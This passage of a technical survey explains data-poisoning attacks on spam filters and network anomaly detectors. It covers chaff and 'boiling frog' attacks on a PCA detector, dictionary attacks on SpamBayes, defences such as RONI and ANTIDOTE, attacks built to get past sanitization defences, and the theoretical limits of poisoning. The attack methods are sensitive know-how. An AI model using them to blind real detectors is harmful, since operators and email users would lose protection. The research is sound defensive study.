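| Attacker | Attacks missed with 10% extra traffic |
|---|---|
| No chaff | 3.67% |
| Locally informed | 28% |
| Globally informed | 38% |

The uninformed attacker did worst. With about 30% extra traffic, the globally informed attacker escaped detection more than 90% of the time, although Nelson thinks the operator would probably notice that much chaff. The 2008 abstract gave a slightly lower figure for the locally informed scheme, 24% at the same volume, and reported that 4% extra traffic was enough to double the miss rate.

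These percentages refer only to the links along one route. A link carries many flows, so adding 10% to its traffic could mean multiplying a small flow several times. The attack adds little traffic compared with the network's capacity, but anyone measuring that flow directly would almost certainly notice it. Operators use the detector because they usually don't measure individual flows.

A detector that misses attacks might only need a lower threshold. To check this, Nelson varied the threshold across its whole range and recorded the share of attacks the detector caught and the share of normal slots in which it raised a false alarm. A good detector catches nearly all the attacks with few false alarms. A detector that guessed at random would have to raise alarms in half of all normal slots to catch half of the attacks.

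With 10% chaff from the locally informed attacker, the detector was much worse at every setting, and with 20% it was close to random guessing. An operator who wanted to catch half the attacks at 20% chaff would get roughly 1,000 false alarms a week. These results are averages over 144 experiments, each with chaff on a different flow. They appear to be for attacks on the flow that carried the chaff, so the detector may still have been useful against attacks elsewhere in the network.

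### Raising the amount slowly

Operators retrain such a detector regularly because traffic patterns change. A patient attacker can therefore start with very little chaff and add more every week. The researchers named this the "boiling frog" scheme, after the folk tale that a frog will stay in water that heats up slowly enough.

Nelson modelled the attack with weekly retraining. The operator trains the first detector on a week of clean traffic. Each week after that, the attacker sends chaff, and the operator trains a new detector on the slots that the current one did not flag. The attacker increases the chaff by a fixed factor each week. A sudden large amount would mostly end up in the discarded slots, whereas a small amount passes and makes the next detector a little more tolerant.

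When traffic on the attacked links grew by 5% a week, the detector was missing 50% of attacks after three weeks. At 15% a week, it was missing more than 70% after the same time. Even at 2% a week, it was missing more than 50% within ten weeks. The detector flagged only about 5% of the chaff under the slower schedules. It flagged much more under the 15% schedule at first, but after a month the training data contained so much chaff that the detector again flagged only about 5%.

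An attacker who adds chaff for only one week must raise traffic by about 18% to get the same 50% miss rate. Nelson compares this with "only a 5% average traffic increase" over the three weeks. That comparison understates how much chaff the slow scheme needs, because growth of 5% a week compounds to almost 16% after three weeks. *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors* (2009), an earlier abstract on the same scheme, also describes a large reduction in chaff. The weekly figures suggest that the scheme's main benefit is that no week looks very different from the one before.

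All these multi-week results come from synthetic traffic. Nelson had six months of real Abilene data, but its patterns shifted so much that the detector often performed poorly from one week to the next even without an attacker. Any effect of the chaff would have been hard to separate from these failures. So Nelson modeled each flow as a combination of regular cycles lasting from an hour and a half to a week, random noise and occasional harmless surges. These models generated many weeks of traffic whose statistical properties never changed.

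Nelson argues that steady traffic is the easiest case for the detector, so an attack that works there should also work on real traffic. This is reasonable evidence that the detector is vulnerable, but the exact timings may not apply to a real network, where natural changes in traffic could hide the attacker's gradual push or partly undo it. The failed attempt to use real data also raises a more basic doubt about how reliable the detector was before any attack.

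Slow poisoning is sometimes harder than this. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (2020) tested it on neural networks that monitor industrial equipment and keep learning while they run. The attacks worked, but the attacker often had to supply more poisoned data than the detector had originally trained on.

### Does the attack belong with integrity or availability?

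Like Huang and colleagues, Nelson classifies the chaff attack as an integrity attack, and also calls it targeted because it concerns one chosen flow. *Integrity Attack Case Study*, in the 2019 textbook by Joseph, Nelson and colleagues, keeps both labels and contrasts the attack with SpamBayes poisoning, which disrupts users' normal activity.

The integrity label correctly describes what the attacker wants. Nelson's attacker wants both the chaff and the flood to go unnoticed until the flood has succeeded, and would prefer that the operator keep using the detector, because a replacement might be better.

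The harm to the operator looks more like a loss of availability, at least under the broad 2006 definition by Barreno and colleagues, which counted both false positives and false negatives. With 20% chaff, no threshold usefully protects the poisoned flow. The detector compares a single number, the squared residual of the whole network, with a single threshold, so lowering the threshold to catch attacks on that flow also causes more false alarms from all the others.

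A victim is less likely to notice a chaff attack than a dictionary attack. When Priya's poisoned spam filter blocks real messages, sooner or later somebody asks why she hasn't replied. Nelson reports that chaff reduces detections and false alarms together. If the operator leaves the threshold formula alone, the poisoned detector raises fewer alarms, which may look like an improvement. The detector is no longer useful, but the operator has no reason to find out until an attack gets through. The chaff attack is therefore intended as an integrity attack, though part of its effect is that of an availability attack. It doesn't show that anyone can use chaff to make an operator switch a detector off.

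### The version that would cause false alarms

An attack meant to make the detector unusable would have to flood the operator with false alarms. In their 2008 abstract, Rubinstein and colleagues said their future work would include ways of poisoning the detector to raise its false positive rate. They seem never to have published such an attack. Nelson's thesis, two years later, neither includes one nor lists it among its open questions, and the 2019 chapter is again about evasion. Somebody outside the group may have built one since, but the well-known results on this detector all concern missed attacks.

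There is some evidence that bad training data can cause false alarms even without an attacker. In *Sensitivity of PCA for Traffic Anomaly Detection*, Ringberg, Soule and colleagues (2007) studied a version of the detector that measures the variety of addresses and port numbers in the traffic instead of its volume. Their data included a November 2005 outage on Géant, a network that connects European research institutions. At one point 75 of its 77 incoming links carried no traffic, yet the detector raised alarms for fewer than 13% of the links. The outage had added so much variance that PCA included it in the normal subspace. Ringberg and colleagues expected the distorted subspace to produce more false alarms on ordinary traffic as well, but they could not measure this because nobody had checked which alarms from that period were genuine.

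They also found that the detector could become a nuisance even without an outage or an attacker. On Géant, the share of alarms that were false ranged from 3.1% to 15.8% depending on how many components, from two to six, the normal subspace had. When traffic was grouped differently, going from six components to eight raised the share from 9.2% to 31.6%. The usual rules for choosing the number of components were unreliable. A small disturbance may be enough to make a detector this sensitive unusable.

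In the two-flow network, an attacker could send 30 units of chaff along the target flow in every slot of the training week and then stop. Constant traffic adds no variance, so the component and the threshold would not change, but the detector would learn an average for the target flow that is 30 units too high. Once the chaff stopped, ordinary traffic on that flow would be about 30 units below the learned average, or three times the distance that triggers an alarm. The detector would then raise an alarm in practically every slot until the operator retrained it.

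This attack would take five times as much chaff as the evasion attack in the same example, and its effect might not last. All the alarms would have the same cause, so a careful operator could work out what had happened, and retraining on the next clean week of traffic would repair the damage. The example is only arithmetic on an invented network, but nothing in the detector's design obviously rules the attack out, and it would be simple to test on the Abilene data.

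### Slow poisoning meant to disrupt

Chan-Tin, Heorhiadi and colleagues did use gradual poisoning to make a system useless to its users. *The Frog-Boiling Attack* targets network coordinate systems, which give each computer a position in an imaginary space so that the distance between two positions predicts the delay between the computers. File-sharing programs can use these positions to find nearby computers without measuring the delay to every one. Each computer works out its position by repeatedly asking others for theirs, measuring how long each reply takes, and adjusting its own position to be slightly closer to or further from theirs.

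A dishonest computer can easily disrupt this process by reporting random positions. Earlier researchers had therefore added filters that reject a report if it differs too much from recent ones. The filters have to accept some change because internet delays vary, and they learn how much to accept from reports they accepted before. An attacker can exploit this in the same way as weekly retraining. The attacking computers report positions that are only slightly wrong, then increase the error with each report.

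Chan-Tin and colleagues tested this on about 400 machines in PlanetLab, a worldwide network of research computers. Without an attack, the typical error in the predicted delays was below 15%. When 5% of the machines were attackers, the error reached 28% after two hours and 57% after 14 hours. The researchers judged the system unusable by then, because it put pairs of neighbours in the wrong order of distance more than 40% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

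With 11% attackers, steps of 10 milliseconds produced an error of about 60% after 16 hours. Steps of 50 or 100 milliseconds did less damage, and steps of 250 failed because the filter rejected them. The filter did stop large lies, which its designers had tested it on.

The attack also worked against two stronger defences. One relied on a core of trusted machines that attackers could not influence, and the other, called Veracity, had several machines check every reported position. In both cases the attackers split the network into two groups that drifted apart in the imaginary space. The evidence of harm is weaker for the defence with trusted machines. With 20% attackers, the distance between the groups grew to more than twice the distance between members of the same group, but the typical error in predicted delays did not increase, so users may have noticed little.

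In one version of the attack, the filters cause part of the disruption. The attackers slowly push a few victims to positions far from everyone else. The victims report those positions honestly, but the other machines' filters reject the reports as outliers. Chan-Tin and colleagues point out that this cuts the victims off from the rest of the system. Like the dictionary emails used against SpamBayes, this attack makes a filter block harmless input, but it works without anyone labeling data.

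## Which defences were proposed, and how well do they work?

Nelson and colleagues, who designed the dictionary attack on SpamBayes, proposed two defences against it. Reject On Negative Impact (RONI) tests each email before the filter learns from it, and the other method resets the filter's thresholds afterwards. Rubinstein and colleagues, who designed the chaff attack on the network detector, built ANTIDOTE, which changes how the detector measures variation. RONI caught every dictionary email in its tests, and ANTIDOTE roughly halved the number of attacks that chaff could hide. But the simulated attackers did not try to get around either defence.

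### Testing each email before learning from it

RONI checks directly whether an email would harm the filter:

1. Draw 20 training messages and 50 validation messages at random from the mail the filter already has.
2. Train one filter on the 20 messages, and another on the same 20 plus the new email.
3. Run both filters on the 50 validation messages and compare their mistakes.
4. Do this five times with fresh samples and average the results.
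5. Discard the new email if it did too much damage on average.

Nelson and colleagues tested this defence on 105 dictionary emails of seven kinds and 120 ordinary spam messages. Every dictionary email reduced the number of correctly classified ham messages by at least 6.8 on average, and no ordinary spam message reduced it by more than 4.4. Any cutoff between those two numbers catches all the attack emails and rejects none of the ordinary spam.

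About half of the 50 validation messages were ham, so a single dictionary email made the filter stop recognising more than a quarter of the ham it had been getting right. The same email would do far less harm in a real inbox. RONI magnifies the damage because its base set, the sample it trains on, has only 20 messages. Most words in a validation email never appear in the base set, so a single dictionary email turns them into strong signs of spam. In an inbox of 10,000 messages, many more of those words have appeared before, and one attack email changes their scores much less.

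The magnification also affects harmless emails. Training on an ordinary spam message that shares some words with the validation ham can reduce the number of ham messages classified correctly by up to 4.4, or nearly a fifth of them. The gap between 4.4 and 6.8 therefore leaves less margin for error than a perfect result suggests. The researchers, who called the experiment preliminary, proposed a cutoff only after seeing the results and did not test any ordinary ham. Even with a cutoff fixed in advance, finding no wrongly rejected messages among 120 would be compatible with a true wrongful rejection rate of about 2.5%.

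### What RONI costs on a larger scale

Nelson later ran a bigger test, with inboxes of about 1,000 messages and base sets of 100. This version of the defence tests each new email on three pairs of samples. It sets its cutoff beforehand by measuring how much 50 known messages, half of them ham, change the filter's accuracy. It rejects a new email if its effect on accuracy for either ham or spam is more than three standard deviations worse than the median of those 50.

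RONI again rejected every dictionary email, and each one was more than five standard deviations from the median. The table shows how the filter performed when attack emails made up 1% of the training messages:

| Attack | Ham labelled ham, without RONI | Ham labelled ham, with RONI | Spam labelled spam, without RONI | Spam labelled spam, with RONI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 95% | 80% | 87% |
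| Aspell dictionary | 66% | 95% | 98% | 87% |
| Usenet word list | 47% | 95% | 99% | 87% |
| Every possible word | 5% | 95% | 100% | 87% |

The top row shows the effect of running RONI when nobody is attacking. RONI wrongly rejected 2.8% of ordinary ham and 3.1% of ordinary spam, and the filter then recognised slightly less ham. Most of the lost ham was labelled "unsure" and only 0.3% was labelled spam. The filter caught more spam than before, perhaps because RONI had removed some ordinary emails that resemble attack emails and make the filter less accurate.

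RONI may also slow the filter's learning. A new kind of spam may look unlike earlier spam and share more words with ham. Training on it could then hurt the filter's accuracy on old mail, and RONI would exclude it from training even though the user labelled it correctly. Owners retrain their filters largely to keep up with new spam, so this could matter more than losing 3% of ordinary messages. Nelson raised the problem but did not measure it.

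RONI also needs a lot of computation, because it trains new filters for every email. Checking 1,000 examples this way means training a model 1,000 times, as Müller, Roschmann and Böttinger (2021) point out in *Defending Against Adversarial Denial-of-Service Data Poisoning Attacks*. This is tolerable for SpamBayes, since training only means counting words and the base set is small, but it would be impractical for a model that takes hours to train.

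### Why focused attacks get through

RONI can only detect damage to the messages in its validation set. A focused attack targets a message that has not arrived yet, and the validation messages may share few of that message's unusual words.

In the 2008 test, RONI could not distinguish focused attack emails from ordinary ones. Nelson's larger test found the same weakness. RONI removed 7% of the attack emails when the attacker knew 10% of the words in the target email, and 25% when the attacker knew all of them. The rate rose because an attack email with more of those words also shares more words with other people's messages.

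RONI removed a quarter of the attack emails, but this did not help much. It raised the share of target emails labelled ham from 0% to 21% when the attacker knew every word of the target, and from 6% to 19% when the attacker knew half the words. Each attack used only about ten emails, so the seven or eight that remained often seem to have been enough to keep the target from being labelled ham.

### Keeping the base set clean

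RONI judges new emails by how training on them affects the filter's performance on old ones, so the filter's owner has to trust the old ones. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, note that such a trusted set may be expensive or impossible to collect. An owner who can collect a large one could train on it alone. Koh et al. consider it an open question whether a defence that uses a small trusted set can stop attackers without also rejecting unusual but harmless examples.

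If an attack email is already in the base set, RONI measures little harm from a second one. Under the SpamBayes formulas, words found only in the attack emails score 0.84 before the second email is added and 0.91 afterwards, so most of the harm has happened before RONI tests it.

If 1% of the mail is poisoned, a random sample of 20 messages has about an 18% chance of containing at least one attack email. RONI would probably still work, since roughly four of its five trials would be clean. If 10% is poisoned, the chance rises to 88%, and nearly every trial would be contaminated. A larger base set doesn't solve the problem, because even at 1% poison, a sample of 100 messages contains an attack email 63% of the time. RONI is therefore much safer to install before an attack than to use for cleaning an inbox afterwards.

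Other defences that rely on a clean base set have the same weakness. *SAGE* (2026), which proposes a new way of cleaning training data, describes tests of five such defences, all of which collapsed when less than 1% of the base set was poisoned. One of them, an image detector, did worse than random guessing with a single poisoned image in its base set of 100. These are not spam filters, so the figures may not apply to RONI. *SAGE* itself learns from a small set of examples that someone has checked and labelled as clean or poisoned.

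### Refusing very long emails

Capping the length of training emails is a much simpler defence and would rarely interfere with normal mail. Nelson found that fewer than 1% of the ham messages in the experimental collection had more than 5,000 tokens, and fewer than one in 10,000 had more than 25,000. Real mail may be longer, because the collection's editors had removed many attachments.

A cap of 25,000 words per email would still allow a serious attack. With only the 25,000 most frequent words from Usenet and control of 1% of the training messages, Nelson made the filter misclassify 19% of ham. With the full Aspell dictionary, which has almost four times as many words, the figure was 18%. A cap of 5,000 would force the attacker to split the list across many more emails.

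### Moving the thresholds

RONI is meant to keep bad emails out of training. Nelson and colleagues' other defence allows them into training and then corrects for their effect. If an attack raises the scores of all emails, the owner could raise SpamBayes's two thresholds as well, θ₀ for ham and θ₁ for spam.

For example, suppose two ham messages score 0.05 and 0.10, and two spam messages score 0.60 and 0.65. An attack adds 0.30 to each. With the usual thresholds, both ham messages are now "unsure", but they still score lower than both spam messages because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the order. A threshold anywhere between 0.40 and 0.90 would separate the ham from the spam.

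To find suitable thresholds, the defence trains a filter on half of the training mail and uses it to score the other half. For any possible threshold t, it then calculates

g(t) = (spam below t) / (spam below t + ham above t)

Both quantities count mistakes a single threshold at t would make. When t is low, few spam messages fall below it and many ham messages lie above it, so g is near 0. As t rises, g approaches 1. The defence sets θ₀ where g is 0.05 and θ₁ where g is 0.95. Another version uses 0.10 and 0.90, which leaves a narrower band of unsure messages.

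In the experiments, the poisoned filter no longer labelled any ham as spam, and it labelled only a moderate amount as unsure. But it labelled almost all spam as unsure, even when attack emails were only 1% of the inbox. The researchers concluded that the defence had failed to separate the two kinds of mail.

A dictionary attack raises some scores more than others. Clear spam already scores close to 1, so its score can hardly rise. Ham starts near 0, but a ham message with many poisoned words can end up above 0.9, among the spam. Once some ham scores higher than some spam, no threshold can fully separate the two.

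The rule for θ₁ probably makes the result more extreme. For g to reach 0.95, 19 spam messages must score below the threshold for every ham message above it. Suppose the validation half contains 2,500 ham and 2,500 spam, and 100 of the ham messages score above some threshold. The rule accepts that threshold only if at least 1,900 spam messages score below it. If ham and spam are mixed together near the top of the scale, θ₁ ends up above nearly all the ham, and therefore above nearly all the spam as well.

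For Priya, the hypothetical user who gets 60 spam messages a day, this defence would remove the false positives, but the filter would still save her little work. Almost all her spam would land in the unsure folder along with some of her real mail, and she would have to read through that folder. If her email program left unsure messages in the inbox, she would see nearly all her spam there instead.

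### Measuring spread with medians

The network detector measures variation by squaring each distance from the average, so a few large bursts of chaff count for a great deal. ANTIDOTE replaces the ordinary standard deviation with the median absolute deviation (MAD), which responds much less to extreme values:

MAD = median of |rᵢ − median(r)|

S = 1.4826 × MAD

Here r₁, r₂ and so on are measurements. S is the median of their distances from their own median, multiplied by 1.4826. This factor makes S equal to the standard deviation when the data follow a normal distribution. Doubling the largest bursts usually leaves S unchanged, because a median depends on the order of the values and not on how extreme the largest ones are.

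In the invented network with two flows, 30 units of chaff in a fifth of the time slots turned the detector's first component towards the target flow. The robust measure gives a different picture:

| | Standard deviation | Robust spread, S |
|---|---|---|
| Main flow | 10 | 10 |
| Target flow, clean | 3 | 3 |
| Target flow, chaff in a fifth of the slots | 12.4 | 4.15 |
| Target flow, chaff in half of the slots | 15.3 | 22 |

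With chaff in a fifth of the slots, the target flow's robust spread is still far below the main flow's, so the component turns only part of the way towards the target flow. The direction with the largest robust spread lies about 30 degrees from the main flow, and its spread is 10.5. A later attack of 60 units on the target flow still leaves a residual of about 50 units, compared with almost none in the ordinary detector, so ANTIDOTE would raise an alarm.

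This protection stops working if the attacker sends the same bursts in half of the slots (bottom row of the table). The bursts then affect the median, and the component points along the target flow again. This attack raises the average chaff from 6 to 15 units per slot.

### Finding the directions and setting the alarm

Linear algebra can find the direction of greatest spread exactly when spread is measured by the standard deviation. There is generally no efficient exact method when it is measured by the median absolute deviation (MAD), so ANTIDOTE uses PCA-GRID, an approximate search that Croux and colleagues published in 2007.

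In two dimensions the search is simple. Every direction is a mixture of two starting directions,

w(φ) = cos(φ) w₁ + sin(φ) w₂

and the program tries evenly spaced angles φ from −90 to 90 degrees, keeping the one with the largest robust spread. A network with 54 links has 54 dimensions, too many to try every combination. PCA-GRID therefore keeps a current best direction and combines it with one link at a time. After it has gone through all the links, it halves the range of angles and goes through them again, so each round makes a finer adjustment. When it has found the first component, it removes that component from the data and searches for the next.

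ANTIDOTE also changes the centre from which the ordinary detector measures traffic. It replaces the average, which chaff can shift, with the spatial median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the measurements.

The last change concerns the alarm threshold. The original formula assumes that residuals follow a normal distribution, but the researchers found that large residuals were more common than this predicts. With PCA-GRID, the old formula set the threshold so low that it would have flagged too much ordinary traffic. They replaced it with a threshold from the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and allows for more extreme values:

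Q = c + b ln(1 / 2β)

In this formula, β is the false alarm rate the operator wants, c is the median of the squared residuals, and b is their rescaled median absolute deviation. For one false alarm in 1,000 slots, the threshold is c + 6.2b. Both c and b are robust, so a few extreme residuals in the training data cannot move the threshold far.

### How ANTIDOTE performed

Nelson ran ANTIDOTE through the same Abilene experiments as the original detector. On clean data, ANTIDOTE performed very slightly worse than the original. At every level of chaff, attackers evaded ANTIDOTE about half as often as they evaded the original. A locally informed attacker who added 10% to the traffic evaded the original detector 28% of the time, so the same attacker would evade ANTIDOTE about 14% of the time.

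The difference was just as clear when Nelson varied the alarm threshold. With 10% chaff, ANTIDOTE could still catch nearly all attacks with few false alarms, while the original detector had lost much of its accuracy at every threshold. The area under the curve of detection rate against false alarm rate summarises performance across thresholds, with 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for random guessing. The original scored slightly higher without chaff, but ANTIDOTE was ahead once chaff reached 5%. Beyond 20% chaff, the original's score approached 0.5.

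At 10% chaff, ANTIDOTE beat the original detector on most of the 144 individual flows, often by a wide margin. On the few where it did worse, both detectors were close to perfect. ANTIDOTE also removed the natural blind spot on the two flows between Chicago and Los Angeles. One flow at the Washington site remained moderately exposed with both detectors.

ANTIDOTE also held up better against slow poisoning. When the attacker increased traffic by 1% or 2% a week, fewer than 20% of attacks escaped detection after ten weeks. The original detector missed more than half under the 2% schedule. With faster increases of 5% or 15% a week, the attacker's success peaked after a few weeks and then fell, because the chaff had become large enough for ANTIDOTE to recognise. ANTIDOTE then discarded more and more of it before retraining, whereas the original detector had discarded less and less. These results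 come from the same synthetic traffic as the earlier multi-week tests, so they give little idea of how quickly a real network would recover.

The globally informed attack did the most damage to the original detector but the least to ANTIDOTE, because it approximately solved the problem of fooling an ordinary variance calculation. Crudely tossing a coin in each slot to decide whether to add chaff did at least as well against ANTIDOTE. This suggests how a better attacker might proceed, since a coin toss puts chaff in about half of the slots, and the arithmetic of the two-flow network shows why a median handles that badly. The damage to ANTIDOTE in Nelson's tests was still small compared with what the better-informed attacks did to the original detector.

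None of these experiments used chaff designed specifically to defeat ANTIDOTE. Nelson thought it unlikely that any poisoning could ruin it completely, because it uses robust statistics, but left the worst possible attack as an open question. The halved evasion rate is good evidence that ANTIDOTE beats the original detector against attackers who are unaware of the change, but much weaker evidence about attackers who know of it.

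### When the attacker knows the defence

RONI is an example of data sanitisation, which means removing suspicious examples before training. Koh and colleagues tested what happens when an attacker plans for it. They did not attack RONI or ANTIDOTE themselves, but five automatic methods that look for examples unlike the rest:

- discarding examples far from the centre of their class
- measuring that distance only along the line between the two class centres
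- discarding examples that a model trained on all the data fits badly
- discarding examples that lie outside the main directions of variation, an idea related to the network detector
- discarding examples that are far from their nearest neighbours

Each of the five defences removed the most suspicious 5% of each class. The model was a linear support vector machine, which gives every word a weight and adds up the weights to classify an email. The researchers trained it on 4,137 emails from the Enron collection and let the attacker add another 3%, or about 124 poisoned examples. Without poisoning, the model misclassified about 3% of the test emails. Their best attack raised this to 24%, whichever defence was in use.

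The attack relies partly on putting poisoned examples close together. A single strange email stands out because it has no near neighbours, but several nearly identical ones are each other's neighbours. Training also tends to fit a group more closely than a single example, which lowers the error that some defences use as a warning sign. Koh and colleagues proved that this crowding need not weaken the attack. For this kind of model and a fixed set of permitted examples, copies of two distinct points, one in each class, can have the same effect as any more varied set of the same size.

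Clustering doesn't fool the methods that measure distance from a class centre, because 3% of the data can barely move the centre. For these the attacker treats the defence as a constraint and searches only among examples that it would accept. That search is difficult, since every change to the poison changes the trained model. The researchers made it easier by working backwards:

1. Choose a bad model that makes many mistakes on the test emails but still fits the clean training data fairly well.
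2. Look for poisoned examples that pass the defences and that the bad model fits well.
3. Adjust them until training on the clean and poisoned data together leads to something close to the bad model.

The last step uses a standard condition from calculus. Training stops when the slopes of all the examples' penalties add up to zero, so the attacker chooses poison whose slopes cancel those of the clean data at the bad model:

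Σ_clean ∇ℓ(θ_bad) + Σ_poison ∇ℓ(θ_bad) = 0

Here θ_bad is the bad model's weights, ℓ is the penalty for an error, and ∇ denotes the slope of that penalty with respect to the weights. The full version also includes the term that penalises complicated models. Because the bad model fits the poison well, a defence that discards badly fitted examples may not remove it. One attack based on this condition reached 17% error in 27 seconds, compared with almost five hours for the researchers' improved version of an older approach.

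The same study found that earlier attacks, designed without defences in mind, failed against all the sanitisation methods. A defence that stops only those attacks may therefore give its owner false confidence. RONI's perfect record calls for similar caution, because the dictionary emails it caught were enormous and undisguised. RONI tests emails one at a time, so an attacker could try splitting the dictionary across many emails, each too weak to cross the cutoff. This would take many more emails, and the experiments don't establish whether RONI would accept them.

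The tests by Koh and colleagues favour the attacker in several ways. The attacker knows the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure, and can choose the labels of the poisoned examples as well as their contents, whereas a spammer can usually count only on the label "spam". The poisoned emails also had to satisfy only statistical rules, so a person might see at once that they were nonsense. When the defender used a different training method from the one the attacker expected, discarding badly fitted examples worked much better.

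The damage also varied widely. On a set of handwritten digits, even 3% poison had no appreciable effect. The researchers suspect that text is more vulnerable because it has many dimensions, one for each word, and because its classes are harder to separate. They report only the total error, so it isn't clear how much of the 24% was misclassified ham. If all the errors came from one kind of email, the filter could be useless or mediocre, depending on which kind.

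They deliberately left out another possibility. An attacker might place poison so that the defence discards good training examples, which would damage the model without the poison reaching it. RONI could be open to a similar attack, since it already risks rejecting new kinds of spam.

### Recent tests on spam and intrusion data

Müller and colleagues designed a defence that avoids both RONI's repeated training and its trusted base set. It trains a model on all the data, including the poison, and uses the model to estimate how likely each example's label is. It sorts the examples by that likelihood, finds the point where the values rise most sharply, and discards everything below it. Then it trains again on the rest and repeats the process.

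The defence was tested on seven datasets with 10% poison. On one of them, Spambase, which describes each email by 57 numbers, a small neural network classified 88% of test emails correctly without an attack. Poisoning reduced this to 81%, and the defence raised it to 84%.

On average over the seven datasets, the method wrongly rejected about half as many examples as the best competing method. Its hardest case was Spambase, where it missed more than half of the poison, equal to 5.5% of the training data, and discarded harmless examples equal to another 2.8%. A defence that compares each example's label with those of its neighbours missed slightly less poison but discarded more than three times as many harmless examples.

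This defence would probably not stop a dictionary attack. It flags examples whose labels seem wrong, and the attacks in the test did mislabel examples. But a dictionary email is correctly labelled as spam, and a filter trained on it will also classify it as spam with high confidence.

The newest work on intrusion detectors concerns backdoors, hidden patterns that make a poisoned model misjudge any input containing them. In *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection*, Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors by poisoning as little as 0.001% of the training data. Their defence searches for the features that trigger the backdoor and compares the detector with a reference model derived from it. The owner can then clean the data or remove the affected parts of the network.

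A backdoored detector works almost normally on other traffic, so a test for general harm, like RONI's, would find little. An availability attack has to cause widespread errors to succeed, which gives such a test more to detect. A defence that works against one of these attacks may therefore fail against the other, so RONI's success with dictionary emails is not evidence that it would detect backdoors.

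The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) concludes that most defences applied during training are largely ineffective when poisoned examples have correct labels or look statistically normal. Full dictionary emails have correct labels, but a defence can detect them by their length. Focused attack emails also have correct labels, but they are of ordinary length and have little effect on most other mail, so neither a length limit nor RONI reliably keeps them out.

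## How much damage can a small share of poisoned data do?

Poisoned data can make the right rule impossible to learn, even for a perfect learner. It can also exploit a weakness in how a particular filter learns, in which case a better filter would suffer less from the same data. SpamBayes lost 36% of legitimate email when emails filled with dictionary words made up 1% of its training messages. Theory suggests that most of this loss came from the way SpamBayes learns.

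### Damage that no learner can avoid

Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (1993), asked how much poison any learner could withstand, even with unlimited computing power. In their model, chance hands a share b of the training examples to an adversary, who can replace each one with any input and any label. The adversary knows the true rule and can follow everything the learner does. The learner has to find, with high probability, a rule that misjudges less than a share e of clean examples, whatever the true rule and whatever the mix of inputs. Kearns and Li proved that no learner can guarantee this unless

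b < e / (1 + e)

If a share b of the data is poisoned, the attacker can force an error of b / (1 − b) in the worst case. That is about 1.01% when 1% of the data is poisoned, 11% for 10% and 33% for 25%.

Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, gives a short version of the proof, restated here for email. Suppose a newsletter makes up a share e of a user's mail, and the rest is easy to classify. The learner must infer from its training data whether the newsletter is ham or spam, and the adversary inserts copies with the wrong label. These false copies make up a share b of the training data, and honest copies make up (1 − b)e. When the two shares are equal, the data contains as many copies labelled ham as spam, whichever label is correct. The learner can then only guess, and if it guesses wrong, it misclassifies every copy.

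More data would not help, because the proportions would stay the same. Just below the limit, learning is possible but takes many examples. If Δ is the distance between the poisoned share and the limit, *Sample Efficient Strategies for Learning in the Presence of Noise* shows that a learner needs at least roughly e/Δ² + d/Δ examples, where d measures how flexible the rules are. Halving Δ quadruples the first term.

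Recent theory has not changed the limit much. The 2025 survey *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* still describes the tolerable share of malicious examples as proportional to e.

### Comparing the limit with SpamBayes

The 36% is a share of ham, whereas the 1% in the newsletter argument is a share of all mail. Half of the mail in the experiment that produced the 36% was spam, which the attack hardly affected, so 36% of ham is about 18% of all mail. The 1% is also a lower bound on the worst-case damage, so it doesn't predict what would happen in a real inbox.

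Kearns and Li also proved that if the poisoned share is below e/4, any rule that disagrees with at most e/2 of the training examples in each class will have an error below e, given enough examples. With 1% poison, a learner that found such a rule could therefore guarantee an error of no more than about 4%.

A spammer is weaker than the adversary in the theorem, because the victim labels all the attack emails as spam. In the newsletter example, the spammer could make ham look like spam but could not insert false copies labelled ham. A learner designed with this limit in mind could trust every ham label. SpamBayes does not use this advantage, since it scores each word separately and never checks whether the trained filter still classifies its ham training emails correctly. After a dictionary attack, it would probably misclassify many of those emails too.

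However, the guarantee requires a huge amount of data. The number of examples needed from each class is

m = (24 / e) × (ln N + ln(2 / δ))

where N is the number of possible rules and δ is the acceptable chance of failure. If a rule can use or ignore each of the 98,568 words in the Aspell dictionary, there are 2^98,568 possible rules. For an error of 4% and a failure chance of 5%, the formula asks for about 41 million examples of each class, while the SpamBayes experiment had about 5,000. The formula is cautious, and many learners manage with far less data. But it means that the theorem cannot show that any filter would have kept the error down to 4% in that experiment. There is better practical evidence from the RONI defence, which restored the share of ham labelled ham to 95% in Nelson's test with 1% poison.

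Computing time is another obstacle. Kearns and Li describe a general way to protect a learner that normally needs s examples. They run it on many small samples, in the hope that at least one contains no poison, and keep the rule that best fits fresh data. This tolerates a poisoned share of about ln(s)/s, or 0.7% when s is 1,000. With those values, their proof requires about 8 million runs to keep the chance of failure near 5%.

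### Attackers who choose which examples to change

In Kearns and Li's model, the adversary can replace only randomly selected examples. Diochnos distinguishes this from poisoning in a stricter sense, in which the attacker chooses which examples to corrupt, up to a fixed limit.

An attacker who chooses which training labels to change can nearly double the damage. Suppose the learner sorts inputs into groups and gives each group the label that most of its training examples have. The attacker can reverse a group's label by changing the labels of just over half of its examples. Changing 1% of the examples is therefore enough to reverse the labels of groups that contain almost 2% of the data. Diochnos proves this for rules that depend only on how many of an input's yes-or-no features are "yes", and for learners that choose whichever rule makes the fewest training errors. A spammer could not do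 this by email alone, because the attack requires changing labels that are already in the training set.

An adversary who can change only the labels of randomly selected examples is much less dangerous. With enough data, a learner can reach any desired accuracy as long as the adversary controls fewer than half of the labels. The number of examples required by the standard guarantee grows in proportion to 1 / (1 − 2b)², where b is the share of labels the adversary controls. Compared with clean labels, the learner needs about 4% more examples when b is 1%, and 25 times as many when b is 40%.

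### The breakdown point

Some methods do far worse than these limits require. Statisticians measure one form of this weakness by the breakdown point, the share of the data an adversary must control to move an estimate arbitrarily far.

The numbers 3, 4, 4, 5, 6, 6 and 7 have a mean and median of 5. If an adversary replaces the 7 with 7,000, the mean rises to 1,004 but the median stays at 5. A larger replacement would raise the mean further, so a single false value can move the mean arbitrarily far, however long the list. To move the median arbitrarily far, the adversary has to replace four of the seven numbers, or about half of the data in a long list.

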